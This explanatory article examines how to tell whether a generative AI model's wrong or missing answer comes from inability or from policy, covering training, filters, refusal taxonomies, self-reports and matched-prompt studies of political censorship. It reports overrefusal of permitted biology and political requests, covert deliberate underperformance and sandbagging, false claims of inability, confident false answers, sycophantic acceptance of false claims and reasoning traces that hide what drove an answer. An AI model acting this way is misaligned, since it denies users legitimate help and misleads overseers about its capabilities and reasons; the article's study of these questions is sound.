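# Telling inability from policy in the outputs of generative AI models

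## The possible causes of a wrong or missing answer

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces text, images, sound or code in response to a request. Most people use one through a chatbot, and a chatbot's answers are often wrong, thin or missing. Sometimes the model cannot do better, and sometimes it could, but the developer, the business running the chatbot or a government has chosen to limit its output. The two cases can look identical to the user. Researchers, journalists, regulators and users have worked out various ways to tell them apart, but none is complete.

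Suppose a student asks a chatbot how poliovirus gets into a human cell. The correct answer is that it attaches to CD155, a protein on the cell's surface. The chatbot might instead name the wrong protein, such as ACE2, which the COVID-19 virus uses. It might write two paragraphs on the history of polio vaccination and recommend seeing a doctor. It might say that it cannot help with this request. Or the screen might show "Something went wrong."

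Each of these responses has several possible explanations. The model may have named the wrong protein because it never learned the right one, or a safety program may have reacted to the word "virus" and sent the question to a weaker model. The paragraphs on vaccination could be the best the model can do. They could equally result from training that steers it away from laboratory biology, or from an instruction by a health insurer that runs the chatbot. An open refusal usually results from a decision, but that decision may have been about something else. Training a model to refuse questions on biological weapons can also make it refuse questions on schoolbook virology. The error message may mean that a server crashed or that a filter cut the answer off halfway.

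### The stages that shape an output

The first stage is the training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, puts that model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Material can be missing for several reasons. The newest data dates from 6 August 2026, so later events are absent. OpenAI designed its web crawler to respect sites' opt-outs from training. The company also filters what it collects for quality, safety and personal information, and uses a US government list of piracy sites to help decide which domains to exclude. Where data on a language or subject is scarce, it uses other models to write synthetic examples.

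In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, typically billions of numbers, until the model is good at predicting how a text continues. The resulting base model only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training it to imitate example answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs. Many refusals come from this stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release, describes how the company built stricter rules for users under 18 into post-training. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people can therefore ask the same model the same question and get different answers even when the model is working as intended.

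The operator, who builds a product on the model, then adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes the user's message and that the user usually cannot see. Separate programs called filters check requests or answers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes filters that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in Anthropic's own apps. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the same filters flagged a request sent to Fable 5 through the programming interface, the customer got a refusal unless they had switched on the fallback to the older model. One filter could therefore have produced two of the student's four replies.

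The last possible cause is a fault in the ordinary software that connects everything, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. This code assembles the prompt, calls outside tools such as a search engine, and keeps track of what has happened so far. A fault in it can make a sound model look forgetful or stupid.

Readers of a published score need to know which of these layers it covers. OpenAI ran the system card's benchmarks of challenging prompts with the system-level safeguards off because it wanted to check the underlying model, but users interact with all the layers together.

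### Seven causes and what would undo them

A cause is easiest to pin down by asking which single change would have restored the answer.

| Cause | What happened | Change that would restore the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Training did not produce the skill, although the material was there | A larger model, or more or better training |
| Data gap | The training data had little or nothing on the subject, or only one side of it | Adding the missing material and training again |
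| Side effect of training | Training aimed at something else changed this answer too | Retraining without the spillover, with the developer's rules unchanged |
| Deliberate tuning | The developer trained the model away from this answer | Dropping the rule and retraining |
| Operator instruction | A line in the system prompt forbids or discourages the answer | Deleting the line |
| Filter or rerouting | A separate program blocked the exchange or sent it to another model | Switching the filter off, or sending the request to the model the user chose |
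| Malfunction | A bug or outage damaged the request, the answer or something in between | Repairing the bug; sometimes just asking again |

Some of these causes are hard to separate. A data gap is a kind of inability, but it has a specific remedy, and the responsibility for it may lie elsewhere. Sandbagging, where a model performs below its capability on a test, belongs under deliberate tuning or operator instruction if somebody asked for it, and under side effects if it emerged from training without anyone asking for it.

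Malfunction is an easily forgotten cause. When users complained in August 2025 that Claude's answers had got worse, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* blamed three infrastructure bugs alone and said the company never lowers quality because of demand. This is the company's own account, but it shows how a fault unrelated to policy can look like a deliberate, unannounced downgrade for weeks.

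Researchers can sometimes make the restoring change directly. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does so for models that handle images as well as text, and defines capability on a task X as P(X succeeds | do(prerequisites = a)). The "do" means the experimenter sets the results of the earlier steps by hand. The method compares success with no help, with correct earlier results supplied, and with false ones supplied. For example, if a model fails to find the difference between two bars in a chart but succeeds once it is given their heights, it can subtract but had trouble reading the chart. Most changes in the table are harder to make. Only the developer can retrain a closed model or switch off its filters, so outsiders work mainly with substitutes for these changes.

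### Capability and behaviour

A model's capability is what it can do under some reasonable prompt or setting, while its behaviour is what it outputs under a particular one. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay from the 2023 dispute over that question, drew this distinction early and linked it to the stages of training, with pretraining supplying capabilities and later fine-tuning bringing them out or suppressing them.

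*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" for post-training that only makes behaviours within the base model's reach more reliable, and "creation" for post-training that extends that reach. Reinforcement learning does not automatically count as creation. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the result depends on the state of the base model. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could carry out every component step of a task but failed to learn the whole task through reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution for the training to reward. A modest amount of teaching on combined steps enabled them to start learning. A model can therefore fail to answer because it cannot combine steps that it can carry out individually.

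Whether a model "can" solve a problem is also a matter of degree. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A solution that appears on average once in five attempts has a 67% chance of turning up within five tries. One that appears once in 100,000 attempts has a 0.005% chance in five tries and a 63% chance in 100,000. The model can produce both solutions, but a student who asks once almost certainly won't see the second. Very large numbers of attempts also produce lucky guesses, as Qu notes, particularly where few answers are possible.

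*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as present if average performance across many questions and phrasings is clearly above a baseline, latent if better prompting or a direct adjustment of the model's internal activations brings it out, and absent if only further training would. Under any such definition, one bad reply is weak evidence of inability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists other explanations for a single failed test item: unstable generation, an ambiguous question, or grading software that misread the answer.

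Psychologists have long separated competence from performance. A student can pass a test by cheating, or fail it out of anxiety despite knowing the material. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) observes that people who study language models almost always use this distinction to discount successes and rarely to discount failures, which is the use that matters for the poliovirus question.

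Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the anxious student into mathematics. The standard model of test performance is P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is ability, b is the difficulty of the item, a sets how steeply the odds change, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a tendency, such as caution, they multiply two such curves:

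P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency and A is a scaling factor. Success is likely only when θ is between b₁ and b₂, so a model can fail from too much of the tendency or too little. Their example is a model that likes red and must pick the fuller of two pots. A slight preference for red is enough to make it fail when the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, but not when the blue one holds $200, although its arithmetic is the same in both cases. One of the four tendencies they measured runs from answering without knowledge to excessive reserve. A model with too much reserve would leave the student without an answer even if it could easily have produced "CD155". When they shifted the tendencies of six model families in either direction, tendencies and capabilities together predicted success better than either did alone.

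Commercial products now contain the same distinction by design. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. They behave very differently when asked to find a way into a computer system, even though their capabilities are the same.

### Policies with effects nobody wanted

An output is policy-driven if somebody's choice about what the system should output caused it. This holds even when nobody wanted that particular output, which is often the case.

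On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that capped final replies at 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls at 25 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After complaints, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It withdrew the line on 20 April. The short replies were policy, and the worse code was a side effect that nobody had foreseen.

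Developers foresee other unwanted effects. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. An update in August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Most educational questions now get through, but virology questions still go to a weaker model, so a student's question about poliovirus could be handled either way. Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff in cybersecurity, where, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*, a new filter flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

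A company may also make a model answer poorly on purpose. Anthropic disclosed in the Fable 5 system card that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the methods: altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations, or light fine-tuning. Ready complained that a developer who got bad advice could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable, or a hidden restriction applied. Anthropic had estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company apologised within about a day of the launch and said it would make the restriction visible.

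### Inability on purpose

A wrong or missing answer can result from both inability and policy when a developer deliberately leaves material out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses, such as poliovirus, that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a model of proteins, left out a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) contrasts excluding data to prevent a capability with safeguards that restrict access to a capability the model already has.

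When someone deliberately leaves a subject out of a model's training data, the model cannot answer questions about it because of that decision, so both inability and policy are involved. "Suppression" would be the wrong word, since the model has no answer to withhold, and neither a clever prompt nor disabling a filter will recover one. Supplying the missing material can still help. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that language models trained on filtered data could use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. Showing that a model does not know something therefore does not rule out policy as the cause.

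However, not every gap in the training data results from a decision. A developer chooses to apply a safety filter. When a newspaper opts out of crawling, the newspaper makes the choice and the developer honours it. If little text exists in some language, probably nobody chose the gap.

### Several causes at once

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 had three sources, the last of which was the length limit. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem, because long waits made the program appear frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had sat idle for an hour. A user who resumed an old session on 1 April with the default setting had both problems, one deliberate and one accidental, and fixing either would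 have restored part of the lost quality. That user's loss can't be attributed to the policy or the bug alone, though there is a correct answer to how much each contributed.

One can occasionally estimate each cause's share of the failures from published figures. Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when refused questions were passed on to Opus 4.8, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The difference of 37.62 points comes from refused questions that Opus 4.8, the weaker model, answered correctly. The filters therefore caused at least about 85% of the failures in the second scoring (37.62 of 44.44 points), and Fable 5 could probably have answered most of those questions itself. The rest were Fable 5's own mistakes and refused questions that Opus 4.8 got wrong.

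Removing one cause at a time can also mislead. If the student's chatbot has a filter that blocks virology questions and, behind it, a model tuned to refuse the same questions, then switching off only the filter or retraining only the model will still produce no answer. Either test alone would suggest that the removed cause was not responsible, although each was enough to stop the answer. An investigator can avoid this mistake by removing both, checking that the answer appears, and then restoring them separately.

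## What the model says about its own refusal

The model's reply is the easiest evidence to get about why an answer is missing, since anyone can read it and ask the model to explain it. One difficulty is that "can't" is ambiguous. In "I can't hear the recording" it means "I am unable to", and in "I can't discuss other customers' orders" it means "I am not allowed to". In "Sorry, I can't help with that" it could mean either.

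### Sorting refusals by their wording

Earlier classifications of refusals dealt mostly with safety. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) put refusals based on inability and refusals based on policy into one scheme. Of the 16 categories in its codebook, 14 are reasons for refusing, one is for replies that are not refusals, and one covers an exception for translating or reworking text that the user supplied.

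| Branch | Category | The model declines because |
|---|---|---|
| Should not | Chain of command | the system prompt forbids it |
| Should not | Legal compliance | the act would be illegal |
| Should not | Information hazards | the information could cause harm |
| Should not | Intellectual property rights | the material belongs to someone else |
| Should not | Privacy | the answer would expose personal details |
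| Should not | NSFW content | the material is explicit or offensive |
| Cannot | Modalities | it cannot handle the medium, such as images or sound |
| Cannot | Skill level | the task is too hard for it |
| Cannot | Knowledge cutoff | the event happened after its training data ends |
| Cannot | Unknown information | nobody knows the answer |
| Cannot | Training data limits | the fact existed but was not in its training data |
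| Cannot | Missing context | the user left out something it needs |
| Cannot | Missing identity | it has no opinions or preferences of its own |
| Cannot | Invalid premise | the question assumes something false |

The codebook illustrates each category with sample exchanges. In four of these exchanges, the model replies, "Sorry, I can't help with that." In one, a library assistant's system prompt forbids it to print whole books. In the other three, the user asks for instructions for making a dangerous virus, the lyrics of a song, or an erotic story.

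The team collected refusals from public datasets of chatbot conversations and training examples. GPT-4o proposed labels, and one of eight people checked each refusal, which produced 8,650 labelled cases. Four people then independently labelled 501 of these without seeing the earlier labels. This sample was harder than average because the team had deliberately picked unusual refusals. All four chose the same single category in 27% of cases, and in 10% they used four or more categories between them. Each person's agreement with the majority, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.50 and 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The best automatic classifier matched the majority 52% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. The team also wanted to try OpenAI's o1 as a classifier, but it often refused to label the examples.

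Some categories are hard to tell apart because the difference depends on facts outside the conversation. If a model doesn't know a product's serial number, the number may have been missing from the training data, or it may be something only the user could supply. Nobody can tell without searching the data, which developers seldom publish. The "information hazards" category overlapped with the legal and NSFW categories. A single refusal can also involve both inability and policy, as when a text-only model declines to draw a gory picture.

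Many refusals gave no reason, so the annotators had to infer one from the request. An annotator who sees a bare refusal of a request for bomb-making instructions can reasonably label it a hazard, but is still guessing at the cause. Operator instructions are especially hard to guess because public datasets rarely include system prompts, so the team left "chain of command" out of the classifier's training.

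*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this guessing by coding only the reason stated in a reply. Its scheme comes from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how people use language to do things such as decline an invitation. Coders first record whether the reply performed the task, because some replies contain a refusal but still perform it. For refusals, they record the stated reason, which can be a lack of capacity, a policy, an ethical objection or nothing ("bare"). Finally, they note phrasing such as apologies. "I can't help with that" counts as bare, with or without "As an AI" in front of it. Two of the researchers coded 100 replies and agreed on every action and every reason. Four categories are easier to apply than 16, but the coders probably benefited more from not having to infer an unstated cause.

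The team sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models, and the models refused 77% of the time. Of those refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave none, 6% cited a policy and 1% cited a lack of capacity. These figures describe the reasons the models stated, not what caused the refusals. Developers train models to refuse such requests, so a developer's policy probably lay behind nearly all of the refusals, although few mentioned one. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals and Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical one in 92%, which looks like a difference in how the two companies' models word refusals. The classification leaves out another 2% of cases, in which a safety filter blocked the request and returned an error.

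Researchers who count refusals automatically often don't distinguish inability from policy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes a search for phrases including "i cannot", "i am unable" and "i do not have", with every match counted as a refusal "for safety or other reasons". After the researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to sound warmer, the number of matches on medical exam questions fell from 633 to 50. The count can't show whether the model became less cautious or stopped admitting ignorance. Such phrase lists also go out of date. Li and colleagues found apologies in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in at most 4% by early 2026.

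### Wrong answers without a warning

A refusal at least shows the user that an answer is missing, which a fluent false answer does not. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives an example from October 2024, in which a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo and it replied that it was 3:47 PM. When the user pointed out that it had no access to real-time data, the model agreed and apologised. It had never been able to answer, but its first reply read like a correct one. The student who gets ACE2 instead of CD155 likewise can't tell from the reply that it is wrong.

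If a model doesn't say "I can't", that is weak evidence that it can do the task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) found that every model tested overestimated how likely it was to complete a task, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks.

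A false answer doesn't prove ignorance either. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models often didn't object to a user's false statement, even though they could identify it as false when asked to check. They objected less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend. If the student had written that poliovirus enters through ACE2 "according to my textbook", a model that could identify the error might still have accepted the statement.

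### Asking the model why

A model's explanation of its refusal is only useful if it reflects what produced the refusal. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested a simpler form of self-knowledge, whether models can predict their own behaviour. It measured 12 models on nine evaluations, covering behaviours such as giving in to pushback and lying under pressure, and asked each model how often it would do these things in different situations. The predictions had almost no correlation with what the models did (+0.04). Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to +0.24, but asking it about "capable AI agents in general" instead worked just as well (+0.28). The largest models were no better at identifying their own tendencies. Models also gave more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general.

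One of the nine evaluations measured capability, so it bears directly on claims of inability. Across subjects, the models' self-reports had a correlation of +0.06 with their actual results, while the average results of the other models had a correlation of +0.83. To find out whether a model is likely to know something, it is much better to check whether similar models know it than to ask the model.

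Refusals are easier for models to foresee. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests and their paraphrases, then sent the same requests in fresh conversations. Accuracy ranged from 80% for Llama 3.1 405B to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gondil also calculated sensitivity, which separates real discrimination from a habit of always predicting refusal:

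d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted a refusal. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations, and a model that guesses has a sensitivity of 0. The four models scored between 2.4 and 3.5 overall. Llama could tell the two kinds of request apart but predicted refusal too readily, so its sensitivity was high and its accuracy low. On requests that a model refused only sometimes, sensitivity dropped to between 0.5 and 2.1 and accuracy to between 56% and 79%. Results also vary widely with the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32% on a related test in *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025).

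Explaining a refusal takes more than predicting it, because an explanation has to identify what would have changed the answer. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models about this directly in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. In one example, adding a short misleading statement to a maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models answered no when asked whether the edit would change their answer. Training on such questions improved the scores of three families of open-weight models, but it is unclear whether the improvement came from access to their own decision processes.

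In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026), small open-weight models chose between candidates, such as films, and named a fact that they said was missing from a rejected candidate's profile. Rastogi then added a sentence stating such a fact, or an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and asked again. With three models choosing among four candidates, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57). The effect was not statistically reliable with three other models, or when the original three chose among six candidates. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the fact.

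The rules a model cites when it refuses are not reliable evidence of why it refused, either. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that models cited rules they applied inconsistently. Another model still described its old refusals after researchers had removed its tendency to refuse.

### Abilities that models deny

Models also claim they cannot do tasks that they can do. *Skeptic* (2026) documents an AI coordinator that gave up on several robot tasks as impossible, although each task reached a success rate of at least 90% in another run. In several cases, the coordinator started from a correct measurement, such as an object having moved 1.9 cm, and wrongly concluded that the task could not be done. In others, it judged a task impossible because it had judged a related one impossible, without any failed attempt to support the claim.

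In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted a concept, such as "death", in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by altering its internal activations while it processed the start of a conversation. They then asked the model whether anyone had planted a concept. Its probability of answering "yes" was 0.3% when they had and 0.2% when they had not, so it seemed unable to tell. However, its later layers carried a strong "yes" signal, which the last two or three layers weakened before the output. When the team added a document explaining how such detection might work, the probability rose to 39.9% with a planted concept and only 0.8% without one. A different prompt was therefore enough to show that the model's denial had been wrong. The same document made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model less accurate, so this prompt does not reliably expose false denials across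 models.

There is some evidence that models can report on themselves, though van Duijn and colleagues call it mixed overall. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed a planted concept and named it correctly, but the researchers could verify only those two parts of its reports. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain themselves drew on some access to their own workings that outsiders lack. In both studies, the researchers could check the reports against the model's internals, which someone asking a chatbot about a refusal cannot do.

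Claims of inability are even weaker evidence if the model might be sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if a model falsely claims it can tell two inputs apart, an examiner who can tell them apart can refute the claim by presenting both. The model has to treat them alike, so it gets at least one wrong. The paper also proves that a model that falsely claims it can't tell them apart can behave throughout exactly as a less capable system would, in which case no test of its behaviour will refute the claim.

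### Reasoning that disappears from the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so outsiders can compare the reasoning with the answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used this to audit DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. In February and March 2025 they asked it, in Mandarin, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. For comparison, they added 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2023 wildfires on Maui.

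Twelve of the sensitive topics produced neither reasoning nor an answer. Four returned the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight came back blank. For the rest, the team divided the number of topic words in the answer by the number in the reasoning. On 72 topics, about 11%, the result was zero because the reasoning used words from the topic and the answer used none. This never happened with the 20 comparison topics. Most of the affected prompts involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action.

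To see what else R1's answers left out, the team gave R1's reasoning to another model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated V3's output as the expected answer. R1's answers often lacked words that appeared in V3's, such as "government", "fact" and "transparency". On broad themes, they more often used "innovation" and "enhance", words common in the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily*.

The second comparison is weaker because V3 is a different model with its own style, and it received the reasoning as a bare prompt. The word most often missing from R1's answers was one for "comment" or "review", which may only mean that V3 was reviewing the text it had received. The first comparison is firmer, but its keywords came from the user's prompt, so their presence in the reasoning shows that R1 had taken up the topic but doesn't establish that it knew the facts. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that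 the audit can't identify the cause, and they list the training data, tuning and filtering as possible sources.

A close match between a model's reasoning and its answer doesn't rule out suppression either. On historical topics, R1's answers stayed close to its reasoning, yet about a quarter of those topics triggered one of the two kinds of censorship, possibly because the reasoning had already drifted away from the question. Reasoning can also omit what drove an answer. Van Duijn and colleagues review experiments in which models used hints planted in their prompts but acknowledged this in only a minority of their reasoning traces. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models can increasingly control what their reasoning shows.

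The wording of a refusal is still a good source of hypotheses about its cause. If the student's chatbot replies that it can't discuss pathogens, a restriction is the more likely explanation, and the student can check whether the chatbot answers an equally difficult question about a harmless protein. If it replies that it has no information on the poliovirus receptor, the student can rephrase the question or try a similar model. Neither reply establishes the cause, because a model can claim to have no information when it is able to answer, or cite a rule when it isn't.

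## Comparing answers to matched prompts

Suppose the student's chatbot answers a question about a harmless protein but declines an equally hard one about poliovirus. It can evidently explain how proteins attach to cells, so a general lack of skill probably doesn't explain the refusal. Researchers call requests that differ only in the feature being tested matched prompts. The method works on closed models because it requires only the ability to send requests.

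The comparison does not distinguish between the remaining causes. Even a data gap is possible, since the training data may include a lot about the harmless protein and little about poliovirus.

### The arithmetic of a matched comparison

One pair of answers proves little, because models choose their words partly at random and may refuse either request now and then. Researchers therefore send many requests of each kind and compare the refusal rates. In this invented example, two models receive the same 200 requests:

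| | Sensitive requests refused | Control requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 35 points |
| Comparison model | 10 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 5 points |

The excess, which economists call a difference-in-differences, is (40 − 5) − (10 − 5) = 30 points. Subtracting the control rate removes the model's general tendency to refuse. Subtracting the comparison model's difference removes whatever makes the sensitive requests harder or riskier for both models. The remaining 30 points come from something that mainly affects the first model's answers to the sensitive requests, which could be a developer's rule or a gap in that model's training data.

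The calculation assumes that the two models would otherwise have had the same difference, which fails if the comparison model has unusual policies. Chance also affects the result. With 100 independent requests in each cell, the 95% range around the 30 points is about 17 to 43.

### Political criticism in ten places

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compares requests about places with different laws on speech. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or rarely enforce them. In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. (Meta's money funds the Board through an independent trust, and the Board says the company had no role in the research.)

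The Board used an internet address in Australia to access the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, on servers mostly in the US. It switched off the services' optional content filters and used the same system prompt to instruct every model to follow the user's instructions exactly. The results therefore don't reflect rules that apply only to users in, say, Thailand, or filters that a company adds to its own chatbot app.

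The Board used seven request templates, all in English, with blanks for the place and the target. Two asked for political criticism, as a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support the government. The last two asked the model to justify violence against the target or to write a violent satire. Each place had four targets: an office, a named person, an institution and the government as a whole. The Board sent every request five times and collected 13,524 responses.

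Models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The other templates showed no such gap. Models refused 41% of opinion requests for both groups, and they refused 94% of requests involving violence for the permissive places and 92% for the restrictive ones. Naming a restrictive country therefore did not make models refuse every kind of request more often.

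The average also hides large differences between models. The Board gives these refusal rates for flyers and limericks:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% | 43 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 30 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 29 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% | 28 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | 26 points |
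| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | 1 point |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

These models can write protest flyers. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one against Donald Trump in all five attempts but did not write one against Xi Jinping in any attempt. It wrote that it could not criticise Xi "or any other political leader", but its flyers against Trump contradict this. Gemini 3 Pro usually cited laws against insulting the monarch when it refused requests about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. DeepSeek-V3 mentioned Saudi law and the danger to people associated with the flyer, while Llama 4 Maverick often wrote only that it couldn't help.

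The Oversight Board does not treat these reasons as explanations and says it "cannot determine the cause" of the pattern. The possible causes it lists are biases in the training data, interactions between alignment methods, deliberate restrictions, and combinations of these. Suzor, the Board member who led the research, adds in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate due diligence could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

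Answers to matched prompts are hard to interpret, partly because changing one word can change several things at once. Replacing the UK with Thailand changes the law, the danger to protesters, and the relevant training data. Concern for users' safety may explain some refusals. Among answers that there were no good reasons to protest, 57% of those about restrictive places mentioned "risk" in their stated reasoning, compared with 12% of those about permissive places.

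Local law can hardly explain the result for Taiwan, which protects political speech yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The model may have learned to treat anything close to the dispute between China and Taiwan as sensitive, but the study did not test this.

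The table also shows how much a difference-in-differences depends on the comparison model. Claude Sonnet 4 has an excess of 42 points over GPT-5.2 but only 13 over Llama 4 Maverick. All three models come from American companies, and the data don't identify any of them as the neutral standard.

### Changing only the place name

A tighter design can at least remove accidental differences between requests. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political tasks, such as organising a petition about a pension reform. The requests came in sets of three that differed only in the names of two cities and the word for the government. One version named Chinese cities, another cities in a foreign democracy, and the third used generic town names such as Riverton and Oakvale.

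Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the requests about China and 24.0% of the same requests about foreign countries. They refused 28.5% of the requests about the generic towns, close to the foreign rate, so the mere mention of a place doesn't explain the gap. Kimi, for example, offered a practical framework for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

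Four American models also refused more often when the request concerned China (22.9%) than when it concerned foreign countries (0%). The Chinese models' gap was about 39 points larger. More than a third of that gap could therefore come from something developers in both countries share, such as caution about activities that might endanger people in China.

The Chinese models also refused requests to organise other people more often (59.7%) than requests to research or express a political view (32.6%). Organising raised refusals even when the activity supported the government, but by only 8 points for non-political activities such as a charity book drive. Research on Chinese social media has similarly found that censors are more concerned about collective action than about criticism.

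The Chinese models still refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. One possible reason is that they could not tell criticism from mobilisation. To check, Liu and colleagues showed them the requests in Chinese and asked them only to classify each one. Doubao refused to classify 62 of 432 items, but the three models that never declined correctly labelled 95.2% of the purely critical requests as non-mobilising. Confusion between the two categories is therefore a poor explanation for at least those three models' refusals.

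A broader comparison in the same study gave a much weaker result. The team matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 non-political ones of similar severity and tested whether Chinese models refused the political ones disproportionately. The difference-in-differences was 18.4 points, but about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four gave a difference at least as large (p = 0.243). With so few models, one or two unusual ones can determine the result, and leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini changed the estimate to −0.9 points.

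The place-name experiment avoids that problem because it compares each model with itself. However, it doesn't show why the Chinese models behave as they do, because Chinese and American developers differ in training data, methods and applicable laws all at once. The study also counted blocks by a provider's content-review system as refusals, so it can't distinguish a model's own refusals from blocks by the filters around it. Liu and colleagues list cautious compliance with vague rules, spillover from safety training and the composition of the training data as remaining possible explanations.

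### Subjects the model may not know

In these experiments, the model mostly had to write or plan something, which required little knowledge of the place. Factual questions are harder to match, because the training data may contain less about one subject than another.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on social media. Each model received every question in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

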